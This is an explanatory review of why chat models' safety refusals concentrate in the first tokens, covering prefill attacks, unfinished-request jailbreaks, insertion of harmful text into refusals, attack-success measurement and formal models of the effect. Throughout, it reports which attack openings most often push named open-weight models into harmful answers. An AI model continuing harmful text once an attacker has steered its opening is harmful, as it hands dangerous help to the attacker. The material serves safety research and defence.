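# Token-by-token commitment in language models as a safety vulnerability, and what human speech repair teaches about it

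## How a chat model writes, and what it means to commit to a word

The large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers one small piece of text at a time, and in ordinary use they cannot delete a piece once they have written it. This is usually harmless, but it becomes a safety problem when a user asks for something dangerous and the answer opens by going along with the request. The words already written make similar words more likely, so a model that would have refused at the outset tends to continue. People cannot unsay a spoken word either, but they often stop and correct themselves. Researchers have studied the problem through mathematics, tests of model behaviour, measurements inside models and attempts to train models to change course partway through an answer.

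### One token at a time

A chat model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next word or token. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program drew "all", the next probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your" and small amounts for the rest. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less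 likely token instead of the most likely one.

This procedure is called autoregressive generation because the model generates each token based on the prompt and all the tokens it has written so far. It stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Jurafsky and Martin describe the procedure in eight steps, and the only step that changes the answer adds a token to the end of it.

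The chain rule of probability puts the same thing in symbols. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and all the tokens before it. In the textbook example, the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. If an answer begins badly, the probability of every later token is conditioned on that bad beginning, and later tokens can't change the probabilities of earlier ones. The probability of a harmful answer is also the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening, so training can make the whole product tiny by reducing only the probability of the opening.

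A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the user's message ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The software puts the marker that opens the assistant's turn at the end of the sequence, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software library many developers use to run open models. The answer is whatever follows the marker, so whoever assembles the sequence also controls what text, if any, is already there when the model starts.

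### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular habit of answering or refusing requests. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity.

Two further training stages shape how the model responds to requests, including which ones it refuses. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example in which a user asks for help getting somebody's social security number, and the assistant apologizes, declines and gives a reason. In preference alignment, the training data pair each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and training raises the probability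 of the chosen one. In one example, a parent asks the assistant to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who has been left home alone. The assistant declines in the chosen response, but in the rejected one it cheerfully agrees and asks for the daughter's name.

The refusals this produces are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two open chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They also point to a gap in the training examples, since the people who write them have no natural reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Preference training based on the model's own answers rarely fills this gap, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal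 rarely produces the bad openings it would need to learn to recover from. They call the outcome shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes behaviour mainly in the first few tokens.

### Three ways for a token to be final

Commitment means that a written token stays in the text and shapes every later token. These are two kinds of finality, and a third concerns the reader. Each kind needs a different remedy.

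A written token stays in the context, so it affects the probabilities of everything after it. Developers can train the model to respond differently to a bad beginning. Ordinary decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, also has no delete step. Engineers can add one, for instance a special token that makes the surrounding software discard the text before it. Removing text this way is called withdrawal. If an interface displays words as they arrive, a reader may see them before they are deleted. In the loop that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the program shows the user the sequence only when it is complete, so a system built that way could discard a bad draft before anybody read it.

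A model can still contradict itself. It can write a harmful sentence and then say that it cannot help. This is recovery in place, meaning that the model refuses but the earlier text remains. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, gave models harmful requests that broke off mid-sentence, and the models tended to finish the sentence before refusing. They call the number of tokens before the refusal the refusal distance, and they assume that those tokens are harmful. Committing to a word therefore makes some continuations much more likely than others, but the model can still change course at every step.

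### Prefills, and who can set one

A prefill is an opening of the model's answer that someone else has written and the model must continue. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) define it by comparison with normal generation, in which the model produces its first token from the prompt alone. With a prefill of k tokens, an outsider fixes tokens 1 to k, and the model produces token k+1 from the prompt and the fixed opening. Because the opening is fixed, its probability drops out of the chain-rule calculation, and the attacker no longer has to wait for the model to produce an unlikely opening.

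Prefills have ordinary uses. Jurafsky and Martin give a prompt for classifying a review as positive or negative. It ends partway through the assistant's reply, just after an opening bracket, so the next token will almost certainly be one of the two permitted letters. Hugging Face documents a setting that removes the end marker from the last message so that the model continues that message, and recommends the setting for answers that must follow a fixed data format.

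Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can set a prefill because they control the whole sequence of tokens. With a closed model, it depends on the interface. Anthropic offered prefilling to customers using its Claude models and published a guide to it, but versions from Claude 4.6 onwards no longer accept prefills, according to the software firm Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). An ordinary visitor to a chat website usually can't set one. Prefills are also convenient for researchers, who can use them to put a model in the middle of a bad answer without waiting for it to get there by itself.

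### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented for an imaginary chat model that has just received a harmful request. Each "move" is about a sentence long rather than a single token.

| Point in the answer | Chance that the next move refuses | Chance that the next move complies |
|---|---|---|
| At the very start | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| After a compliant opening | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Without a prefill, the model starts compliantly and then continues in 0.02 × 0.95 of cases, or 1.9%, so it looks safe. With a compliant prefill, the first row no longer matters and the rate is 95%. If further training cuts the chance of a compliant start tenfold, to 0.002, the rate without a prefill falls to about 0.2%. That is an excellent result on an ordinary test, but the rate with a prefill is still 95%.

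Suppose also that the 5% chance of refusing recurs after each sentence. After ten chances, about 60% of the answers are still going (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), and many of the others have refused only after several harmful sentences. So a model may have a fair chance of refusing at some point and still write a good deal before it does.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern in real models. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer, and fed the answers token by token to the base versions of two Llama models. At each position they recorded the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for refusals and harmful answers alike. Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive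 consistency" for the tendency of next-token prediction to continue in whatever direction the text has taken. The later probabilities were around 0.5, which is high for one exact token among many possible wordings but far from certainty. Because these were base models, the result concerns continuation in general and doesn't supply real values for the invented table.

### What an attack success rate counts

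Most experiments on this problem report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge, usually another program, scores as producing harmful output. This rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets and on what the judge accepts, as well as on the model under test.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published success rates usually give the share of requests that succeeded at least once in many tries. They re-examine a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first attack had drawn 392 responses per request and the second only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The imaginary model above, at 1.9% per try, would comply at least once in about 85% of cases if someone asked a hundred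 times, even with no prefill.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also checked how specific and convincing the replies were. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

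Better judges reduce the spread but don't eliminate it. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six common judges with human labels on 400 responses. Their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases in one number, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. Comparisons that use the same judge throughout can also mislead, because its mistakes may affect each system's measured rate differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems each have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of each system's outputs, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

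When an answer changes course midway, the scoring rule largely determines the result. A reply might contain one harmful sentence followed by a refusal. Kim and colleagues count any harm score above zero as a success for the attacker, so this reply would count if the judge's score reflected the harmful sentence at all. Keyword matching would find the refusal phrase and count the attack as a failure. Struppek and colleagues require a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 from both of two judges in any of five tries, so the sentence would have to give strong practical help to count. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports how much a prefill raises compliance over the same model's rate without one, so a model that complies readily in any case can get a low score. Comparisons within one study, with the same judge and number of tries, are much more reliable than comparisons between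 studies.

### Detecting, stopping, repairing

Judging the finished text, even perfectly, would not explain why an answer continued after a bad start. For the answer to recover, something has to detect the problem, the harmful text has to stop, and the text that follows has to repair what was already written. These three steps also appear in research on how people monitor their own speech, and they can fail separately.

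Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect harmful requests. Refusal collapsed under a prefill, but the probe picked up a request's harmfulness about as strongly when the prefill led the model to comply as when the model refused. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Still, it is evidence against the simple explanation that a prefill hides the harm.

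A model can also stop without repair. Its answer may end abruptly or drift to another subject, leaving a usable harmful passage behind. Repair can be recovery in place, where the model rejects the passage but the reader still has it, or withdrawal, where the passage is removed.

Systems outside the model can also block a response. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals that the model writes from blocks by a classifier on the provider's side, which can act before or during generation, and from filters that act on the finished output. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% and the model wrote a refusal on another 6.2%. The classifier therefore produced nearly three quarters of what a user would have taken for the model's refusals.

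## Formal accounts of why refusal sits in the first words

Most theories of shallow safety alignment try to explain measurements that Qi and colleagues published in 2024. They compared the base versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the aligned versions, which developers had trained to refuse. They wanted to find the positions in an answer where this training had changed the model's predictions. Although both models are now old, papers from 2026 still start from the same pattern.

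### What the 2024 measurements found

The comparison relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the aligned model gives probability p(v) to each possible next token v, and the base model gives it q(v), the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and large when the aligned model gives high probability to tokens that the base model gives little. Suppose the only options are refusing and complying. If the aligned model gives refusing a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities of refusing after a compliant opening are 0.05 for the aligned model and 0.04 for the base model, the divergence is about 0.001.

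Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to their 330 harmful instructions. They fed these answers to the aligned and base versions of each model and computed the divergence between the two versions' predictions at every token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once several harmful tokens were in place, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that the divergence for the newer Llama 3.1 8B was about 1.8 at early positions and still about 0.5 at late ones.

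Qi and colleagues also started the base models' answers with a refusal. Without any prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting the answer with "I apologize" cut this to 14.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. The longer opening cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could produce refusals by changing little more than the opening. Harmful prefills had the opposite effect on the aligned Llama model. The judge counted 42.1% of its answers as harmful after a prefill of five harmful tokens and 57.0% after forty, so most of the effect came from the first five.

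Their fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence because they intervened on the first tokens instead of only observing them. They trained the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text, was highest on the first few tokens. So was the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. Six training steps raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, which was much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. After this training, 4.6% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training on the same data.

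### From predictable text to small gradients

Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why training would have little effect on the later tokens. In outline, a base model already predicts the later tokens of a refusal well, so training on them has little to correct.

They first define autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds for the refusals and harmful answers in the safety training data.

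A model computes its probabilities in two stages. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The softmax Jacobian, A, is the table of how much each probability changes when each logit changes slightly. Its size, written ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lyu and colleagues show that

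‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² < 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

When one token already has nearly all the probability, a small change in the logits barely changes the probabilities.

The logits in turn depend on the model's parameters. If C is an upper limit on how strongly they do, the chain rule of calculus gives a limit for every position after t_c:

size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities < C√(2ε)

With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2C. The training loss uses the logarithm of the probability, which divides the limit by a number close to one and so barely changes it. The same reasoning applies to instruction tuning on refusals and to direct preference optimization, a common preference alignment method that trains on a refusal and a harmful answer together.

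For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a refusal's first word starts at 2%, the gradient's size is 0.98. For a later word that the model already predicts at 98%, it is 0.02, or 49 times smaller.

This covers only the first training step, and training takes many. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument by induction. If one step hardly changes the late predictions, the model is still nearly certain of them at the next step, so the gradients there remain small. The certainty weakens a little each time. Their theorem says that after K steps the late predictions are still within a chosen tolerance ε₂ of the base model's, provided that the learning rate η, which scales each step, satisfies

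η ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (αKG)

Here G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and α is a constant that depends on how smoothly the model's predictions vary with its parameters.

### How well the assumption fits real models

The theorem assumes that late tokens are almost certain, but the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured levelled off around 0.5. Setting ε = 0.5 in their formula gives a limit of exactly C, which is no reduction because the gradient never exceeds C, however uncertain the model is. The single-token calculation still shows a contrast, but it shrinks from 49:1 to about 2:1 (0.98 against 0.5). Lyu and colleagues say that the measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption. An average of 0.5 can also come from a mixture of near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a long word, and open choices that would still produce sizeable gradients.

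The number of late tokens matters too, because a small gradient at each one doesn't guarantee that the early tokens dominate the total. Qi and colleagues print the start of a Llama refusal that runs to 325 tokens. If each of the first five contributed 0.98 and each of the other 320 contributed 0.02, the totals would be 4.9 for the early tokens and 6.4 for the late ones. This is only a rough check, since real gradients point in different directions and don't simply add up.

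The learning-rate condition also helps keep a smooth model close to its starting point at every position, because it limits how far the parameters can move over the whole of training. For a tolerance of 0.1, the permitted distance is about 0.21/α when ε = 0.02 and about 0.07/α when ε = 0.5. Lyu and colleagues assume that training still changes the opening from compliance to refusal within that distance.

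The mechanism is therefore plausible and fits well with the high early gradients in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. With realistic probabilities, though, it predicts only a moderate bias towards early tokens and does not show that training leaves later tokens almost unchanged.

### Missing examples as a simpler explanation

A simpler explanation is that the training examples lack harmful openings followed by refusals, a gap Qi and colleagues described. In instruction tuning on refusals, every late token follows an earlier part of the same refusal. Larger gradients on those late tokens would make the model better at finishing refusals, but no example would show it what to do after a harmful opening.

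This explanation fits preference training on fixed pairs less well. The rejected answer is often harmful throughout, so the model does see harmful openings, and training lowers the probability of the harmful tokens that follow. Because of autoregressive consistency, the base model predicts those later tokens confidently, so the gradients that should lower their probability start out small. The pair also does nothing to raise the probability of a refusal partway through the harmful answer.

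Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both found that models recover more often after training on refusals that follow harmful text. This result fits both explanations. Such examples fill the gap in the data, and they also produce large gradients because the model assigns a low probability to a refusal in that position. A better test would keep the ordinary training data and give late tokens more weight in the loss. The model should then recover more often if small gradients are the main problem, but hardly improve if missing examples are.

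Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion to Lyu and colleagues without assuming that late tokens are predictable. Young starts with the expected harm of the finished answer, given the tokens so far and assuming that the model writes the rest. Each new token can raise or lower this expectation. Young proves that the training signal at a position is the covariance between the expected harm and the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. If no possible next token would change the expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position provides no training signal. The harm horizon is Young's term for the point after which the harm no longer depends on further tokens.

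For less clear-cut cases, Young defines the harm information of a position as the share of the variance in harm that its token settles. The training signal at that position is at most a constant times the square root of its harm information. For example, the invented model in the earlier table opened compliantly 2% of the time and then continued in 95% of those cases. If continuing counts as harm 1 and everything else as 0, the first move settles a variance of 0.0177 and the second 0.00095, so the first carries about 95% of the harm information.

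In the same example, the second move contributes little to the overall variance because the model so rarely opens compliantly. Among answers that do, the variance at the second move is 0.0475, which is higher than at the first. In this case, Young's mathematics and the missing-examples explanation are nearly equivalent.

Young concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. This is too strong if later words can still change how harmful the response is. A model that writes one compliant sentence and then stops does less harm than one that writes a full set of instructions, and scoring the two differently would provide a training signal at later positions. Young acknowledges treating the harm score as fixed and known, whereas developers estimate it with an imperfect reward model.

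Young's analysis helps interpret the late divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues report. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so training that targets the opening will also shift later predictions. Young shows that, beyond the harm horizon, these side effects have no correlation with harm. A divergence above zero late in an answer is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to recover. To test for recovery, researchers would have to compare how often the base and aligned models produce refusal words after the same harmful text.

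Young proposes penalising the model whenever it gives too little probability to refusal words after harmful text. In the idealised solution, this adds a constant to the log-odds of refusing at each position. A constant of about 4 would raise the probability of refusal words from 1 in 1,000 in the base model to 5%. The penalty has to be larger when refusal is less likely to begin with, and Young warns that the penalty needed may become impractical deep into a harmful answer.

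Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens at later positions because the model must pass it through a longer context, while parameters that affect early tokens also receive signals from everything that follows. They measure incomplete training by counting the tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. After harmful openings, they found about 45 of these tokens at the earliest positions and 35 later on. If the count measured undertraining, one would expect it to rise with position. They attribute the high early count to a conflict between the two models' preferences. A more basic problem with the measure is that each model's probabilities sum to one, so the base model must favour some tokens more whenever the two models differ at all.

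### Where an answer makes its choice

Sudden commitment can also be explained without reference to how a model was trained. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as safe and unsafe answers, and consider what happens when the end of an output is cut off and the model writes it again. If a story has already mentioned a cat before the cut, the new ending will probably still be about a cat, but if the cut removes the first mention, the new story may be about a dog. They prove bounds on when such a feature settles, and show that it can happen within a narrow window of steps as the possible outputs shrink from a larger group to a smaller one.

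Bayes' rule shows how a few opening words can outweigh a strong initial preference for refusing. If 2% of a model's possible answers are harmful, and a certain compliant opening is 1,000 times as common in harmful answers as in safe ones, then an answer that starts with that opening has about a 95% chance of being harmful. The same logic fits the base models that became much safer after a refusal opening, where the first words shifted the odds toward safe answers.

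If this is right, the first tokens matter because models usually choose there whether to comply or refuse, and moving that choice should move the effect. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. Reinforcement learning on this format mostly affected the short deliberation before the reply. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before training. Because the decision came after the assessment, the decisive token was no longer at the very start of the output.

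### Do errors compound?

A broader argument holds that any autoregressive model will eventually go wrong because its mistakes accumulate. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism as exposure bias: after one error, the model has to continue from a faulty text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares it to a self-driving car that learned by imitating good drivers and slowly drifts off the road. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the argument a simple form in 2023. If each token has a chance e of being an error, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains none is

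(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 37%, so nearly two thirds of answers that long would be wrong.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the formula is accurate only if errors are independent. Language models can look back at everything they have written, and there is evidence that their error rate sometimes falls partway through a text. Independence is a poor assumption for safety, since a refusal opening makes a later slip less likely and a harmful opening makes further harm more likely. The formula also treats every slip as permanent, although a model can correct itself.

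A model with two states shows how much correction matters. At each token, a safe answer becomes unsafe with chance e, and an unsafe one becomes safe again with chance r. In the long run the two flows must balance. If u is the unsafe share, then (1 − u)e = ur, which gives

u = e / (e + r)

The table is an illustration with invented values, all with e = 0.001 and a safe start.

| Chance of recovery per token (r) | Chance of being unsafe at token 1,000 | Average length of an unsafe stretch |
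|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | it never ends |
| 0.001 | 43% | 1,000 tokens |
| 0.01 | 9% | 100 tokens |
| 0.05 | 2% | 20 tokens |

A modest chance of recovery greatly reduces the unsafe share, but it does not prevent the initial slip. In every row, 63% of answers go wrong at least once in 1,000 tokens. Twenty harmful tokens may be enough to reveal a dangerous detail, so the 2% in the last row does not measure safety. With a prefill, the answer starts in the unsafe state, so only r matters at first.

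The least realistic assumption is that r is constant. If autoregressive consistency is at work, recovery should become less likely as harmful text builds up. Qi and colleagues found higher attack success with longer prefills, which is consistent with that.

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, also use a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Unlike the chain in the table, theirs has transition probabilities that change with each training step. They ask how much training it takes before a model that has started refusing almost never stops. In their example, the probability of staying in the refusal state starts at 0.7, and 65 training steps are enough to bring it within 0.01 of 1. Their formula can push this probability above 1, so they rescale the probabilities.

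In the same example, training makes refusals permanent but does not make recovery from a harmful opening any more likely, because the chance of moving from the ordinary state into refusal stays at 0.2. Kao and colleagues tested the approach on three models of about two billion parameters or fewer, using a one-billion-parameter model as the judge, and they say it is unclear whether the results hold at larger scales.

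They simplify further by assuming that a refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model which has refused cannot go on to produce harm. Lyu and colleagues tested something close to this assumption on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short harmful passage and had the model continue. The attack success rate was above 75% for both models, although this figure comes from keyword matching on the next 50 tokens, which tends to overcount successful attacks. The models did not abandon their refusals unprompted, but a long refusal gave them little protection against a few harmful words that came after it.

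## Tests of when models refuse after an answer has begun

If the opening of an answer matters as much as these theories suggest, changing it should change what follows. To test this, researchers can keep the model and the request the same, write part of the text themselves, and see whether the model continues or refuses. Most of these tests use a prefill. Kim and colleagues instead broke off the request mid-sentence, and Lyu and colleagues put a harmful passage in the middle of a refusal.

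### Fifty models and 23 kinds of opening

The largest of these tests covers 50 open-weight models from six providers. Struppek and colleagues used 179 plainly harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared five versions of each of 23 kinds of opening, most of them written by a Gemma 3 model that no longer refused requests. They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to match the number of tries with one.

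The table gives the share of requests for which at least one response counted as harmful. The five-try columns show the highest share among the 23 kinds of opening or, without a prefill, among 23 groups of five responses.

| Model | Five tries, no prefill | Five tries, best kind of prefill | 115 tries, no prefill | 115 tries, all prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
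| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 88.3% | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |

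The last column barely distinguishes the models, because nearly all of them are close to the maximum. Llama 4 Maverick also gave a harmful response to 81.0% of the requests without any prefill, simply because it had 115 tries. The five-try columns show the effect of the prefill more clearly. Kimi-K2-Thinking rose from 7.8% without a prefill to 91.6% with one, so a model that refuses reliably from the start may still have little resistance once someone else has written the first sentence.

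Larger models were no safer. The rate with all prefills stayed between 96.6% and 98.3% across the Llama 3 chat models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It rose with size in one family of Qwen3 reasoning models, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

Across six large models, an opening containing only an agreement to help succeeded for 19.6% of requests on average. Also naming the subject of the request raised this to 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening reached 73.7%. Openings with reversed or broken-up words mostly failed. Fluent text about the harmful subject therefore commits a model much more strongly than a bare agreement does. Autoregressive consistency would predict this, since such text gives the model a clearer direction to continue in.

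The GPT-OSS models' harmful responses averaged 1,754 tokens when the researchers left the reasoning empty. The amount of detail varied between models. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the prefilled responses with responses from versions of the same models with no safeguards. It preferred the prefilled responses in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, but the altered models' responses in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Most of the requests asked for general information, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the success rates don't measure how much practical help an attacker would get.

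### A new chance to refuse after the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of that reasoning. When an attack on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded, nearly all the harmful text was typically in the reasoning, and the answer that followed was often a refusal. The researchers still counted these cases as successes because the reasoning often contained organised instructions or working code. Someone running an open-weight model can read the reasoning, so the refusal comes too late to withhold the harmful text. But it does show that the model can switch to refusing when it moves from reasoning to answering.

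GPT-OSS-120B was more resistant. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused, which kept the attack's success rate at 25.1%. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and put the prefill in the answer, the rate rose to 100%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of prefill.

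With the best kind of opening, skipping the reasoning raised the attack's success rate from 55.3% to 89.4% for Qwen3 14B but lowered it from 96.1% to 66.5% for the largest DeepSeek-R1. A reasoning stage gives a model more opportunity to reconsider, but also to write something harmful.

The resistance of Qwen3-Next Thinking is less certain because it depends on how the researchers combined their two judges' scores. With the best kind of opening, the success rate is 87.7% according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other. It falls to 32.4% only when both must score the same response as harmful, possibly because they score harmful reasoning followed by a refusal differently. An opening tailored to this model raised the stricter rate to 54.8%, and also ending the reasoning early raised it to 83.8%.

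Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, separated the two stages more cleanly. They gave three models harmful reasoning written by another model, but let them begin their own answers. The attack's success rate was about 0% for all three. When the researchers also supplied a compliant opening to the answer, the rate reached 99% in one case. Harmful reasoning did not commit the models to a harmful answer when they generated the first words of the answer themselves.

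### Requests that break off mid-sentence

To find the point at which a refusal appears, Kim and colleagues compared complete harmful questions with versions that lacked a proper ending, most of which also had a short phrase leading towards an answer. They describe six types of question with 30 examples each but report a total of 210, which appears to be correct because their appendix lists seven types.

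The tests covered chat versions of Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 32 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and the base version of the Llama model. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored the responses from 0 to 1. With the zero threshold mentioned earlier, the overall success rate was 26.4% for complete requests and 38.4% for unfinished ones.

The judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as "no harmful content", so a threshold of zero counts some responses as successes even though the judge rated them safe. The difference remains at higher thresholds. The rates are 22.5% and 35.6% with a threshold of 0.2, and 9.2% and 17.5% with a threshold of 0.8. When human judges read responses from the Llama chat model, they counted 24.8% of those to complete requests as harmful, and 47.1% of those to one type of unfinished request. The Gemma judge counted 32.9% and 63.3%.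 It therefore overstated the amount of harm, but by both measures, breaking off the request nearly doubled the share of harmful responses.

A more serious limitation is that the size of the effect depends on whether the text includes the usual chat markers. Without them, an unfinished request works much like a prefill. The Llama chat model's rate rose from 32.9% to 57.9% without the markers, but only from 16.7% to 18.2% with them. The smaller Qwen3 model showed a larger effect with the markers, where its rate rose from 42.4% to 65.5%, than without them, where it rose from 24.3% to 32.6%. Chat services normally add the markers, so the large Llama increase has little bearing on ordinary use, but the large Qwen3 increase is a real concern.

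The base model scored 0% on complete requests because it stopped almost at once, not because it refused, so its score adds nothing to the comparison. Results also depended on the wording of the unfinished request. Some phrases, including ones that signal a correction, led to less harm than the complete question.

### Refusals at the end of the sentence

When a model did refuse an unfinished request, it usually finished the sentence first. Kim and colleagues also found a longer refusal distance for unfinished requests than for complete ones. The distance grew substantially when they told the model to keep going without ending the sentence.

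One explanation is that a refusal such as "I can't help with that" would be ungrammatical in the middle of another sentence. A model that has learned to write fluent text will give the refusal a low probability there, even if the model would readily refuse a few words later, when it may already have written the harmful detail.

The position of the refusals is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the unfinished sentence ends at token 20 of a 200-token answer, 90% of refusals would come after it even if they began at random points. A better test would compare the chance of refusing at the first token of a new sentence with the chance at nearby tokens. The effect of the instruction to keep going is also hard to interpret, because the instruction asks for both a longer response and an unbroken sentence, and either request could delay a refusal. Kim and colleagues have somewhat more direct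 evidence, because strengthening neurons linked to sentence endings made the models refuse earlier.

Refusal distance treats every token before the refusal as harmful, though some may be harmless preamble. It is also undefined for answers that contain no refusal. A model that seldom refuses could therefore have a short average distance, so the metric is informative only alongside the attack success rate.

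Still, the tests of reasoning models had similar results. The models often continued a harmful passage to its end and refused at the start of the next part. Commitment may therefore be strongest within a unit of text, such as a sentence or a stretch of reasoning, and weaker between units.

### Redirecting a refusal

The insertion attack by Lyu and colleagues, described earlier, succeeded more than 75% of the time, even after the model had begun to refuse. Ten harmful tokens could be enough to redirect the answer, and longer passages generally worked better.

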